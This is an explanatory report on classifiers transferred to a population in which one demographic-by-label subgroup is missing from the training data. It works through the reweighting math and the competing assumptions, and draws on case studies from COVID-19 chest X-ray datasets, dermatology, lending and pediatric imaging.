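# Transferring a classifier when one demographic-by-label subgroup is missing from the source data

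## What does it mean for a subgroup to be missing from the source data?

A classifier is a computer model that learns to sort cases into categories from past cases that people have already labeled. Hospitals train classifiers to flag likely disease, and banks train them to flag likely default. The people a model is used on often differ from the people in its training data, a difference that machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, or dataset shift. In one form of it, the training data contains no examples of some combination of demographic group and outcome, although such people exist where the model will be used.

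Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records from two demographic groups. One group's records include both healthy and ill people, but the other group's include only healthy people, perhaps because its ill members went to a specialist clinic. A second hospital, which treats ill people from both groups, wants to use a model trained on these records. The counts below are invented, with 1,000 people at each hospital to keep the arithmetic easy.

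| | Group A=0 | Group A=1 |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, healthy (Y=0) | 500 | 300 |
| First hospital, ill (Y=1) | 200 | **0** |
| Second hospital, healthy (Y=0) | 450 | 350 |
| Second hospital, ill (Y=1) | 50 | 150 |

### Source, target and the four shares

The first hospital's patients are the source population, which supplies the labelled training data. The second hospital's patients are the target population, on which the classifier will be used. The label Y, which the classifier predicts, is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The demographic attribute A is also 0 or 1. The features X are everything else the classifier receives, such as scans, blood tests and age.

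The share of the population with a given label and attribute is written α in the source and β in the target, with the label first in the subscript and the attribute second. In the example, α₀₀ = 0.50, α₁₀ = 0.20, α₀₁ = 0.30 and α₁₁ = 0, while β₀₀ = 0.45, β₁₀ = 0.05, β₀₁ = 0.35 and β₁₁ = 0.15. The subgroup with Y=1 and A=1 is missing because its source share is zero but its target share is not. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) study exactly this problem and use this notation in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*.

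Placing the zero there is only a convention. Ying and colleagues point out that it could fall on any of the four combinations. For example, a clinic that sees members of one group only once they are ill would have no healthy people from that group in its data. Renaming the labels would turn its problem into the one in the table.

The second hospital knows X and A for its patients but not Y. It can count 500 people in group A=1 but cannot tell that 350 of them are healthy and 150 are ill, so it does not know the β shares in the table. In *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) study a harder version of the problem, in which the unlabelled data also lack the demographic attribute.

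### Predictive probabilities depend on the population

The classifiers at issue here produce a predictive probability: the probability that Y=1 given what is known about a person, in a stated population. The population has to be stated because two people with identical records can have different predictive probabilities in different places. Bayes' rule gives the reason. For someone in group *a* with features *x*,

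P(Y=1 | x, a) = P(x | Y=1, a) P(Y=1 | a) ÷ [P(x | Y=1, a) P(Y=1 | a) + P(x | Y=0, a) P(Y=0 | a)].

The vertical bar means "given". The rule combines how common illness is in the group with how typical the features are of ill people and of healthy people.

Suppose X records only whether a scan shows a shadow, and that in group A=0 the shadow appears in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people at both hospitals. In the source, 160 of the 200 ill A=0 patients have it, as do 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so the predictive probability of illness for an A=0 patient with a shadow is 160/210, or 76%. In the target, the shadow appears in 40 ill and 45 healthy A=0 patients, so the probability is 40/85, or 47%. The shadow is just as good a sign of the disease in the target, but the probability is lower because a smaller share of A=0 patients there are ill.

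For group A=1, P(Y=1 | A=1) is zero in the source, so the numerator is zero, and so is the predictive probability for every possible scan. In the target, 30% of A=1 patients are ill.

### Rare, wholly absent, or absent in one combination

A missing combination is easy to confuse with two more familiar problems.

The more common case is a subgroup with few examples. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) describes models that predict occupation from a written biography and do worse on female attorneys, partly because the training data contain too few of them. A standard response is to give each scarce example more weight, which often works. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, most of which have small subgroups rather than empty ones. The smallest subgroup has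 56 training images in Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, and 506 in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The paper reports worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy in whichever subgroup the model handles worst, and uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises average error, as its baseline. Rebalancing the final classification stage raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where an attribute was misleadingly tied to the label in training, and by 11.9 points where one label was scarce. On datasets whose test images included attributes unseen in training, the same step lowered it by 0.4 points. Those datasets concern unfamiliar backgrounds and varieties of object, not demographic groups, so the size of the effect may not carry over to patients. But the lack of any gain is expected from the arithmetic of weights, worked through below.

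At the other extreme, a whole demographic group can be absent, so that both entries in its column are zero. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a heart-failure dataset made up entirely of men. Such records don't show what women's measurements look like, with or without heart failure, but a simple count by sex reveals the gap.

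When only one combination is missing, counting records by group or by label doesn't reveal it. In the hospital example, 30% of source records come from group A=1 and 20% carry the label "ill", and neither figure looks alarming. The gap appears only when the records are cross-tabulated by group and label. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in clinical data, where healthy cases usually far outnumber diseased ones, a group may be well represented overall but poorly represented, or unrepresented, among people with a given outcome. The source still provides more to work with than the all-male dataset, because it includes plenty of ill people, all from group A=0, and plenty of A=1 people, all healthy. Ying and colleagues accordingly distinguish this problem, in which the source contains both the label and the group but not their combination, from zero-shot learning, in which the category itself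 is new and the model needs outside help, such as a written description of the category.

The distinction also affects which published results apply. *Subpopulation shift* usually means a change in the proportions of subgroups, but researchers define the subgroups differently. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026), for instance, the term means that only the sizes of the demographic groups change, while the joint distribution of features and labels within each group stays the same. Under that definition, correcting the group sizes is enough to estimate error on the target. The hospital example doesn't fit that definition, because the proportion of group A=1 that is ill goes from zero to 30%.

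### Why no weight can fill an empty cell

Reweighting, or importance weighting, gives each training example a weight equal to its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. If only the subgroup shares differ, each example's weight is β/α for its subgroup. If the target shares were known, each healthy A=0 record would get a weight of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9, each ill A=0 record 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, and each healthy A=1 record 0.35/0.30, or about 1.17. The 1,000 source records would then represent 450, 50 and 350 people, matching the target exactly in three of the four subgroups.

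That adds up to 850. The other 150 people are the ill A=1 patients, whose weight would be 0.15/0, which is undefined. Choosing a huge weight by hand does not help, because the source data has no records to apply it to. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1,000 again only inflates the three cells that were already there.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved the general result in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. Write R for a classifier's average loss on the target, where loss is the numerical penalty for a poor prediction, and J for the weighted average loss on the source. If every kind of case found in the target also occurs in the source, J equals R, and training on J is as good as training on R. If some kind of case occurs only in the target, J leaves out the part of R that comes from those cases. J is then smaller than R for every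 classifier, provided the loss is always above zero, as the usual ones are. In the hospital example, a model that predicts every A=1 patient is healthy gets 150 of them wrong, and J includes no penalty for those errors.

The classifier can still work well despite this. Fang and colleagues tested a reweighted model on coloured points in a grid of four squares, with training data from only two. The model did well on all four squares with one arrangement of the colours and failed completely with the other. The weighted training loss does not indicate which case applies. Their remedy adds a small labelled sample from the target, including its unseen part, so it cannot be used at the second hospital, which has no labels.

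If the source instead had three ill A=1 patients in its 1,000 records, each would get a weight of 0.15/0.003 = 50. The resulting model would be unreliable because three people would represent 150 patients, but the method would still be defined, and more data would make it more stable. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same distinction for weights based on features: estimates have high variance when the source probability is small, and the method does not apply without modification when that probability has no positive lower limit. When the subgroup is missing, collecting more records from the first hospital would not help if whatever excluded ill A=1 patients from the first 1,000 records also excludes them from later ones.

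Methods that adjust a trained model's probabilities without changing its training require the same division. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) and *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) both correct a source model by dividing the label's frequency within a group in the target by its frequency within that group in the source. For A=0 patients with a shadow, such a correction correctly changes 76% to 47%. For A=1, the source frequency is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

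### What stays the same between the two populations

Without target labels, the analyst has to assume something about how the source and target populations are related. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) explains that if both features and labels may shift freely, any distribution of labels is compatible with the target features, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which is right. Three assumptions matter here.

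| Assumption | Held fixed | Free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How likely each label is, given the features | How common each set of features is |
| Label shift | The distribution of features, given the label | The proportions of the labels |
| Conditional invariance | The distribution of features, given both label and attribute | All four subgroup shares |

**Covariate shift** suits cases where selection depends only on the inputs. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a study that discards noisy CT images, which changes the mix of images but not the relationship between an image and tumour volume. If the attribute counts as an input, a missing subgroup generally violates the assumption. Suppose the shadow appears in 40% of ill A=1 people and 10% of healthy ones. The probability of illness for an A=1 patient with a shadow is then zero in the source and 60/95, or 63%,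 in the target. The exception is a finding that no healthy A=1 person has. The source contains no A=1 records with that finding, so there is no source probability to compare with the target's, and the assumption holds only vacuously. Dropping the attribute from the inputs does not generally fix the problem. Among all patients with a shadow, the probability of illness is 67% in the source and 56% in the target.

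**Label shift** is the natural assumption when the label causes the features. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses diagnosis as its example, since diseases cause symptoms and a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. The assumption can mislead, as in the hospital example. There, 20% of patients are ill in both populations, so under label shift there would be nothing to correct. But the shadow appears in 80% of the source's ill patients and only 50% of the target's, because three quarters of the target's ill patients come from a group in which the disease is visible less often on a scan. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk construct a similar case with age, in which illness rises from 40% to 50% among the old and falls from 20% to 10% among the young, leaving the overall rate at 30%. Label shift can still hold if the model ignores the attribute and the disease looks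 the same in both groups, but the second condition is a medical claim that records with no ill A=1 patients cannot support.

**Conditional invariance** is a weaker assumption. It applies label shift separately within each demographic group, so patients with the same group and label look alike in the two hospitals (ill A=0 patients, for example), while the number of patients in each cell may change in any way, including from zero to a positive number. Ying and colleagues defend it with their own two-hospital example, arguing that a given disease in a given demographic group should produce the same imaging features wherever the scan takes place. That is plausible but not certain. Dockès and colleagues warn that models may fail on data from different imaging devices, and a new scanner at the second hospital could change the images of both healthy and ill patients.

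The assumption applies only to the three subgroups present in the source, because the source has no ill A=1 patients to compare with those in the target. For group A=1, this means the analyst can use the 300 healthy people in the source to learn what healthy A=1 people look like in the target, then search for the ill among the A=1 target patients who do not fit.

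## Where has this kind of gap occurred in data about people?

The clearest documented case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers wanted classifiers to recognise the disease on chest X-rays, but few hospitals had released large image sets covering both infected and uninfected patients. Many teams therefore took COVID-19 images from one public collection and comparison images from another. In one popular pairing, the COVID-19 patients were adults and the comparison patients were small children.

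### COVID-19 on children's chest X-rays

The children's images came from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China, whose public set contains 5,856 chest X-rays of patients aged one to five. Some had bacterial or viral pneumonia and others were healthy, but none had COVID-19. *Tiled sparse coding in eigenspaces for the COVID-19 diagnosis* (2021) combined this set with 576 images of adults with COVID-19.

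| | Adults (A=0) | Children aged 1 to 5 (A=1) |
|---|---|---|
| No COVID-19 (Y=0) | **0** | 5,856 |
| COVID-19 (Y=1) | 576 | **0** |

Children with COVID-19 are absent, like the ill A=1 patients in the hospital example, but so are adults without COVID-19. This second gap makes the problem worse because neither age group contains both labels, so a model could get every label right just by telling adults from children. In the first hospital, group A=0 included both ill and healthy patients, so a model could learn from that group how the disease changes a scan.

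In *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020) traced where the public images came from. The best-known collection of COVID-19 cases, gathered from publications and websites, then held about 650 images, 450 of which showed COVID-19. Most of the rest showed other respiratory diseases. The youngest patient was 20 and the average age was 54. Keeping all 650 images and adding them to the Guangzhou set would have filled three of the four cells and left only children with COVID-19 missing, exactly as in the hospital example.

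Such children were not rare in the population. By January 2023, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Children's Hospital Association had counted 15.24 million child cases in the United States, according to *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, a study of how physicians can help correct a classifier.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 studies and reviewed in detail the 61 that were relevant and well enough documented. Sixteen of the 61 used the Guangzhou images as a comparison group, commonly without mentioning the patients' ages. The reviewers warned that the resulting models would look better than they were because they were merely distinguishing children from adults. They judged none of the models in the 61 papers fit for potential clinical use, though for many reasons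 besides this one.

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes how one team discovered the problem in its own model. The team used a prize-winning public database with 1,341 normal images, 1,345 of viral pneumonia and 219 of COVID-19, and one version of the model reached 94.5% accuracy. When the team mapped the image regions that most influenced each prediction, the physicians noticed that these included areas around the shoulder, where children's bones are still developing. A check of the sources showed that every normal and viral pneumonia image came from a child, while the COVID-19 patients varied in age but were mostly adults. The database therefore had no adults without COVID-19 and few, if any, children with it.

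The team next replaced the children's images with images from a large US hospital collection and retrained the model. Accuracy fell to 67.2%, which suggests that much of the original 94.5% came from age and other differences between the collections. The fall doesn't measure harm to children, because both the model and the test images had changed.

### Measured effects on the absent combinations

Experiments that create the gap deliberately give more reliable numbers. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) selected training data in which diagnosis matched sex perfectly, so two of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis were empty. They tested the model on patients whose diagnosis was unrelated to their sex, and compared it with a model trained on a similar number of images without the artificial link. They measured AUROC, the probability that a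 model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

The link lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66 for heart failure in one hospital's patients. For pneumonia, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in one large public collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 in another. The heart-failure figures are less certain because that test had only 111 patients, while each pneumonia test had 1,000. The models were given only the X-ray, not the patient's sex. This offered little protection, because networks that Jabbour and colleagues trained to identify sex from the X-ray reached an AUROC of at least 0.96.

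Those scores pool patients from combinations that were present in training and combinations that were absent. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) separated the two groups in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, although their attribute was the collection an image came from, not a characteristic of the patient. They trained four networks on COVID-19 images from one collection and comparison images from another. They then tested the networks with the collections swapped, so every test image belonged to a combination absent from training.

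The size of the drop depended on the direction of the swap. In one direction, the networks recognised 84% to 94% of COVID-19 images when the collections matched those in training, and 4% to 8% after the swap. In the other direction, the figure fell from at least 98% to between 42% and 80%. In a third merged dataset, blacking out everything outside the lungs did not fix the problem. Dhont and colleagues took this as evidence that the networks were using overall differences in brightness and contrast, not text or symbols at the edges.

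*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) also concerns image source rather than age. The training data combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications, with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single US hospital. The model lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. Its predictions depended partly on the letters that mark a patient's left or right side and on the position of the shoulders in the image.

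### What has changed in chest X-ray data

These failures date from a time when researchers were assembling data in a hurry. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four later or better-documented collections. It found that sharpness and contrast still revealed the label in COVIDx, a merged set from 2020, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals. The test covered only image properties, so it does not show that the patients' ages match. At least one dataset now includes the missing combination. *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models* (2024) used a private set of 5,641 X-rays from children up to 16, labelled either COVID-19 or normal.

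Some developers now also have access to much larger hospital archives. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a model trained on 341,355 examinations from 15 US hospitals and clinics that performed about as well as expert readers on 20,000 unseen examinations. The review still advises caution about public datasets because poorly documented mixtures remain in circulation. Outsiders can rarely check results from private datasets.

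### Skin cancer on dark skin

A similar gap may exist in the data used to train classifiers on photographs of skin lesions. If Y=1 means that the lesion is cancerous and A=1 that the patient has dark skin, the subgroup that could be missing is cancer on dark skin. The evidence is weaker than for chest X-rays because most public datasets do not record skin tone, so nobody can count the cancers in each group.

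*Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* identified 54 public datasets used in 132 published papers and found that skin type was largely unreported. In an audit cited by *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label. A more recent review of reviews, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, counted 35 public datasets, three of which included skin tone. The ISIC archive, an international collection cited by 21 of the 37 reviews, does not systematically record skin tone.

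Where researchers do know skin tone, dark skin is scarce, appearing in fewer than 2% of the images in *Lesion identification and malignancy prediction from clinical dermatological images*. The paper notes that this may partly reflect the disease, since skin cancer is more common in people with light skin. Even a representative sample would contain few cancers on dark skin. The published figures suggest that cancer on dark skin is very rare in the data overall. They don't establish that it is absent, though a small dataset could easily contain no examples.

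*Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that algorithms trained mainly on light skin did significantly worse on lesions from people with darker skin. It also describes an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian patients that performed poorly on White Americans, which suggests that the make-up of the training data matters, not just how hard lesions are to see on dark skin. But these training sets underrepresented some groups of patients among both benign and cancerous lesions, so the results cannot show how much of the drop in performance came from the missing cancers alone. Measuring that requires images labelled with both diagnosis and skin type. Researchers have begun to add these labels, for example by labelling the skin type in existing atlas photographs for the Fitzpatrick 17k collection.

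### Loans and bail

Lending data have a different kind of gap. A bank learns whether someone defaults only if it approves the loan, yet it may use the resulting model on every applicant. Similarly, a defendant can fail to appear in court only if a judge has released them, so the data for a model of flight risk have no outcomes for people who stayed in jail. Researchers call these selective labels, because a past decision determines who has a label. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that efforts to make a classifier fair can go wrong when they rely on such data.

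The bank has no outcomes for the applicants it refused, whether they would have repaid or defaulted. Among approved applicants, some repay and some default, usually in every demographic group. If Y=1 means default, all four combinations of A and Y can therefore have plenty of records even when the bank refused half of its applicants. In the hospital example, by contrast, the clinic that treated ill A=1 patients removed people according to both their group and their illness.

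Selective labelling can still leave one combination empty if past decisions were very cautious towards one group. Suppose a bank approved thousands of applicants from group A=0 but only 40 from group A=1, each with a 2% chance of default. The probability that none of the 40 defaults is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. In that case, the bank's records would contain no defaults from group A=1, although many of the group's applicants might default if the bank became less selective. If the bank had refused everyone in group A=1, both of the group's combinations would be empty.

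An empty cell that arises this way needs different assumptions. The 40 approved people probably had unusually high incomes, so those who repaid would not resemble everyone in group A=1 who would repay, which violates conditional invariance. Covariate shift may fit better, as in a simulated lending example by Kallus and Zhou, where approval depends only on recorded features and an applicant with given features is equally likely to repay whether or not the bank approved them.

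That simulation has 100,000 applicants, and Kallus and Zhou's real data come from police stops in New York. Their work therefore shows how selective labels can cause bias, but not how often real loan or bail records lack an entire demographic-by-label subgroup.

### People whom studies leave out

Kehrenberg and colleagues note, without giving counts, that clinical trials often exclude pregnant women for safety reasons, and that those who take part are often too few to be informative. Excluding pregnant women normally removes them whatever their outcome, so the resulting gap is more like the one in the all-male heart-failure dataset than the one in the hospital example. The data would lack a single combination of pregnancy and outcome only if pregnant women entered it by another route, such as a registry that records harmful reactions but not uneventful treatment.

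The shortage of children in medical images is better documented. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public datasets, 117 of which gave enough information about age. Children accounted for 4,558 of the 489,743 patients in those datasets, or 0.9%. By comparison, they accounted for 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems. Some of the difference comes from formal rules that exclude children, such as those of UK Biobank, a large British research collection.

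Erdman and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart using four image collections made up mostly of adults, then tested them on healthy children aged ten or under. The models raised false alarms more often for younger children, whichever collection they were trained on. Young children have larger hearts relative to their chests, so a healthy child's heart can look like an enlarged adult heart. Adjusting the contrast of the images did not remove the effect.

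In this case a whole group is nearly absent, rather than one combination of group and label. Transfer from adults to children doesn't always fail. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about pneumonia, using a model built from 46,947 adult X-rays. The two findings are compatible, since the signs of pneumonia may differ less with age than normal heart size does.

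### Why these gaps arise

**Inclusion rules** based only on group membership, such as a minimum age, remove a whole group from the data. A rule based on both group and outcome, like the specialist clinic's in the hospital example, removes only one combination of the two.

Merging datasets can create a gap that neither original dataset appeared to have. The Guangzhou images were a reasonable resource for studying pneumonia in children, and the COVID-19 collection was a reasonable record of a new disease, but a gap arose when researchers used one as the comparison group for the other. Merging can also remove the information needed to notice the gap. Erdman and colleagues found 16 datasets that repackaged images from other public sources. Eight of them drew on sources that recorded patients' ages, but none of the eight kept the ages. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that the merged database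 with the Guangzhou children recorded which dataset each image came from, but nothing else about the patient.

Past decisions also shape data outside lending and bail. Kallus and Zhou point out that police forces collect arrest data mostly in heavily patrolled areas, and that risk tools for child welfare learn only from cases that caseworkers chose to investigate. Whether such decisions leave a combination of group and label empty depends on how strict they were towards each group. The labelled records alone cannot show how strict the decisions were, because they omit the people who were screened out.

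**Small samples** can miss a subgroup entirely by chance. If a subgroup makes up 0.1% of a population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of its members, and a random sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. This is the only cause that more data from the same place can be expected to fix.

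## Why does a classifier carried over unchanged misjudge the missing subgroup?

A model that fits the source population perfectly can still be wrong about the missing subgroup, because the correct probabilities differ between the source and the target. The size and pattern of the error depend on whether the model receives the attribute A and whether the analyst adjusts its output afterwards. Ying and colleagues compare their method with two simple baselines. One applies the source probabilities to the target unchanged, with or without A as an input. The other ignores A and corrects only for a change in how common the label is.

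### When the model uses the attribute

All 300 of the first hospital's A=1 patients are healthy, so in the source the probability of illness is zero for everyone in that group. In the target, it is above zero for any A=1 patient whose features an ill A=1 patient could also have.

Real models rarely output exactly zero. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The weight on A affects only A=1 patients. Lowering it always improves the predictions for the 300 healthy ones, and there are no ill ones whose predictions would get worse, so training lowers the weight without limit. Analysts usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, which keeps the weight finite. An A=1 patient then gets a small positive probability, but its size depends on the penalty and the number of healthy A=1 records,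 not on how common illness is in the group.

Such a model may still rank A=1 patients sensibly, because a shadow on the scan raises the score in both groups. A decision tree can lose even the ranking. Once the tree splits on A, every record in the A=1 branch has the same label, so the tree stops splitting there and gives every A=1 patient the same score.

Models that predict the label and the attribute together have the same problem. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues note in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2025) that, with ordinary training, these models assign zero probability to combinations absent from the training data.

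### Errors in the group that the source does cover

Group A=0 has both ill and healthy patients in the source, but the model can misjudge it too. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability of illness divided by the probability of health. For A=0 patients,

target odds = source odds × (β₁₀/α₁₀) ÷ (β₀₀/α₀₀).

The source model is therefore right about group A=0 only if β₁₀/α₁₀ = β₀₀/α₀₀, meaning the ill and healthy shares have changed by the same factor. In the hospital example, the ill share fell to 0.25 times its source value and the healthy share to 0.9 times its source value, so the probability of illness for an A=0 patient with a shadow should fall from 76% to 47%.

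If we add up the source model's probabilities over the second hospital's 1,000 patients, we get about 99 expected cases in group A=0, which actually has 50, and none in group A=1, which actually has 150.

### When the model does not use the attribute

Leaving A out of the inputs seems to remove the problem, since the model can no longer assign zero to a whole group by name. But its score still depends on A indirectly. Write s(x) for the source probability of illness given the features alone, and s₀(x) for the same probability among A=0 patients. The score s(x) is an average over the two groups, and group A=1 contributes zero, so

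s(x) = s₀(x) × P(A=0 | x) in the source.

The score equals the score an A=0 patient with these features would get, multiplied by the probability that someone with these features belongs to group A=0. The more clearly the features point to A=1, the closer the score gets to zero.

When the shadow is the only feature, it is a weak predictor of group. Of the 240 source patients with a shadow, 210 belong to group A=0, so the score is 76% × 210/240, or 67%. The correct value for an A=1 patient with a shadow is 63%, so the error is small. For patients without a shadow, the score is 5%, but the correct value for an A=1 patient is 22%. That error affects 90 of the 150 ill A=1 patients.

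A real scan contains far more information. Suppose an A=0 patient with a given scan's features has a 76% probability of illness, but 95% of source patients with such features are in group A=1. The model's score is then 76% × 5%, or about 4%, almost as low as if the model had the group as an input.

Medical images often reveal the patient's demographic group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of a network trained only to diagnose chest X-rays. The classifier identified sex with an AUROC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, found that the chest X-ray features of large pretrained models identified sex almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99.

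### Correcting only for how common the label is

An analyst who knows that illness is more or less common in the target may apply a label-shift correction. If the model ignores A, the corrected score is

c(x) = r₁s(x) ÷ [r₁s(x) + r₀(1 − s(x))],

where r₁ = (β₁₁ + β₁₀)/(α₁₁ + α₁₀) is the factor by which the overall share of ill people has changed, and r₀ = (β₀₁ + β₀₀)/(α₀₁ + α₀₀) is the same factor for healthy people.

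The factors r₁ and r₀ are the same for everyone, so the correction raises or lowers all scores together and never changes the order of two patients. If the source model ranks an ill A=1 patient below a healthy A=0 patient, the corrected model does too. A score of zero also stays at zero. In the hospital example, r₁ and r₀ both equal 1, so the correction leaves every score unchanged.

The formula treats all of the target's ill patients as if they looked like the source's ill patients, who all belong to group A=0. This assumption also distorts estimates of how common illness is. The target hospital has no labels, so it must estimate the share of ill patients from the features. A common approach is to find the mixture of source-like ill and healthy patients that matches the target's features. In the source, 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients have a shadow. In the target, 18% of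 all patients have one, which gives an estimate of 11% ill, although the true share is 20%.

Using 11% in the formula makes some predictions worse. The score for a patient without a shadow falls from 5% to 3%, while the right value over both groups is 12%. The correction assumes that fewer shadows mean less illness, but many of the ill belong to a group whose disease is harder to see.

### A worked example with four clusters

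Ying and colleagues test their method on simulated data simple enough to work through by hand. Each person has four features, and each subgroup forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster with variance 1 in every direction. Each cluster is centred one unit along its own axis: healthy A=0 on the first, ill A=0 on the second, healthy A=1 on the third and ill A=1 on the fourth. The first three subgroups each make up a third of the source, while each of the four makes up a quarter of the target.

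For clusters of this kind, the density of each subgroup at a point x is proportional to e raised to the coordinate on that subgroup's axis, with the same constant for all four. The equal shares cancel, which leaves

- right target probability: (e^x₂ + e^x₄) ÷ (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃ + e^x₄)
- unchanged transfer without A: e^x₂ ÷ (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃)
- label-shift correction: 2e^x₂ ÷ (e^x₁ + 2e^x₂ + e^x₃).

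At the centre of the missing subgroup, (0, 0, 0, 1), the right probability is (1 + e)/(3 + e), or about 0.65, while unchanged transfer gives 1/3. The ill share has risen from 1/3 to 1/2 and the healthy share has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2, so r₁ is 1.5 and r₀ is 0.75, and the correction raises 1/3 to exactly 1/2. The same formulas give the values at the other three centres.

| Centre of subgroup | Right probability | Unchanged transfer | Label-shift correction |
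|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, A=0 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Ill, A=0 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Healthy, A=1 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Ill, A=1 (missing) | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The correction is right at both healthy centres, too high for ill A=0 people and too low for ill A=1 people. These errors occur because the correction has a second e^x₂ where the right answer has e^x₄, so it attributes the extra illness to people who already looked ill.

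These are probabilities for someone whose group is unknown. If the model is also given A=1, the correct value at the missing centre rises to e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the source model's value drops to 0. For group A=0, the ill and healthy shares both fell from 1/3 to 1/4, so a source model that uses A is correct for that group. The design therefore omits the additional A=0 error in the hospital example.

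The errors also affect decisions. If a classifier marks people as positive when their probability of being positive exceeds one half, it marks about 70% of the missing subgroup as positive with the right probabilities, 43% with the label-shift correction and 24% when transferred unchanged.

### Why more data or a larger model does not help

The formula for unchanged transfer omits x₄, the only feature whose average differs between the missing subgroup and a point with no distinguishing features. The three source subgroups have the same distribution of x₄, so it carries no information about the label in the source. A model trained on a few records may give x₄ some weight by chance. With more records, that weight shrinks towards zero, which is correct for the source but harmful in the target.

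A larger model would not fix the error. It can represent the source probabilities more exactly, but those are the wrong probabilities for the target. Testing on held-out source records would not reveal the problem, because the model is accurate on them.

Image classifiers also do worse on combinations missing from their training data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise two properties of an image at once, such as colour and shape, while holding back some combinations. In one test, each property had three values, and each value appeared with only one value of the other property. Accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on the unseen combinations than on the seen ones. Using four times as many training images did not close the gap, but showing the networks more combinations did help. This test held back six of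 nine combinations, a larger share than the one subgroup in four that is missing in this report's problem. When only three of nine were held back, accuracy at recognising coloured digits still fell by about 78% on the missing combinations, though for some properties, such as the orientation of a shape, it fell by only 3%.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions, without further training. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. Larger models tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on this task, but they often differed in other ways. In 26 comparisons where only model size varied, the larger model did worse in 16, and the average change was −0.6 points. On a harder task with two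 misleading attributes, it was −4.2 points. The amount and quality of the training data predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than model size did.

### How the attribute becomes a shortcut

In machine learning, a shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Membership in group A=1 is a very strong shortcut in the hospital source because every member is healthy. Suppose a healthy A=1 patient has an ambiguous scan. The model could learn the subtle signs that separate this scan from a diseased one, or it could lower its disease score whenever the bones or body shape suggest A=1. Lowering the score is easier and never causes an error in the source.

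Usual training methods can add to this preference. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in simple classifiers fitted to the features of a pretrained network, the usual penalty on large weights favours features that vary a lot from one example to another. Such features need only a small weight to move the score. If age or sex accounts for much of the variation between scans, the classifier can therefore rely on it while incurring little penalty.

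Holstege and colleagues then rescaled the features so that every direction had the same variance (whitening). This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points but gave no significant gain on a language task. Their training data contained all four combinations of label and attribute. With one combination missing, whitening would still remove the advantage the attribute gets from its higher variance, but A=1 would still perfectly predict health in the training data.

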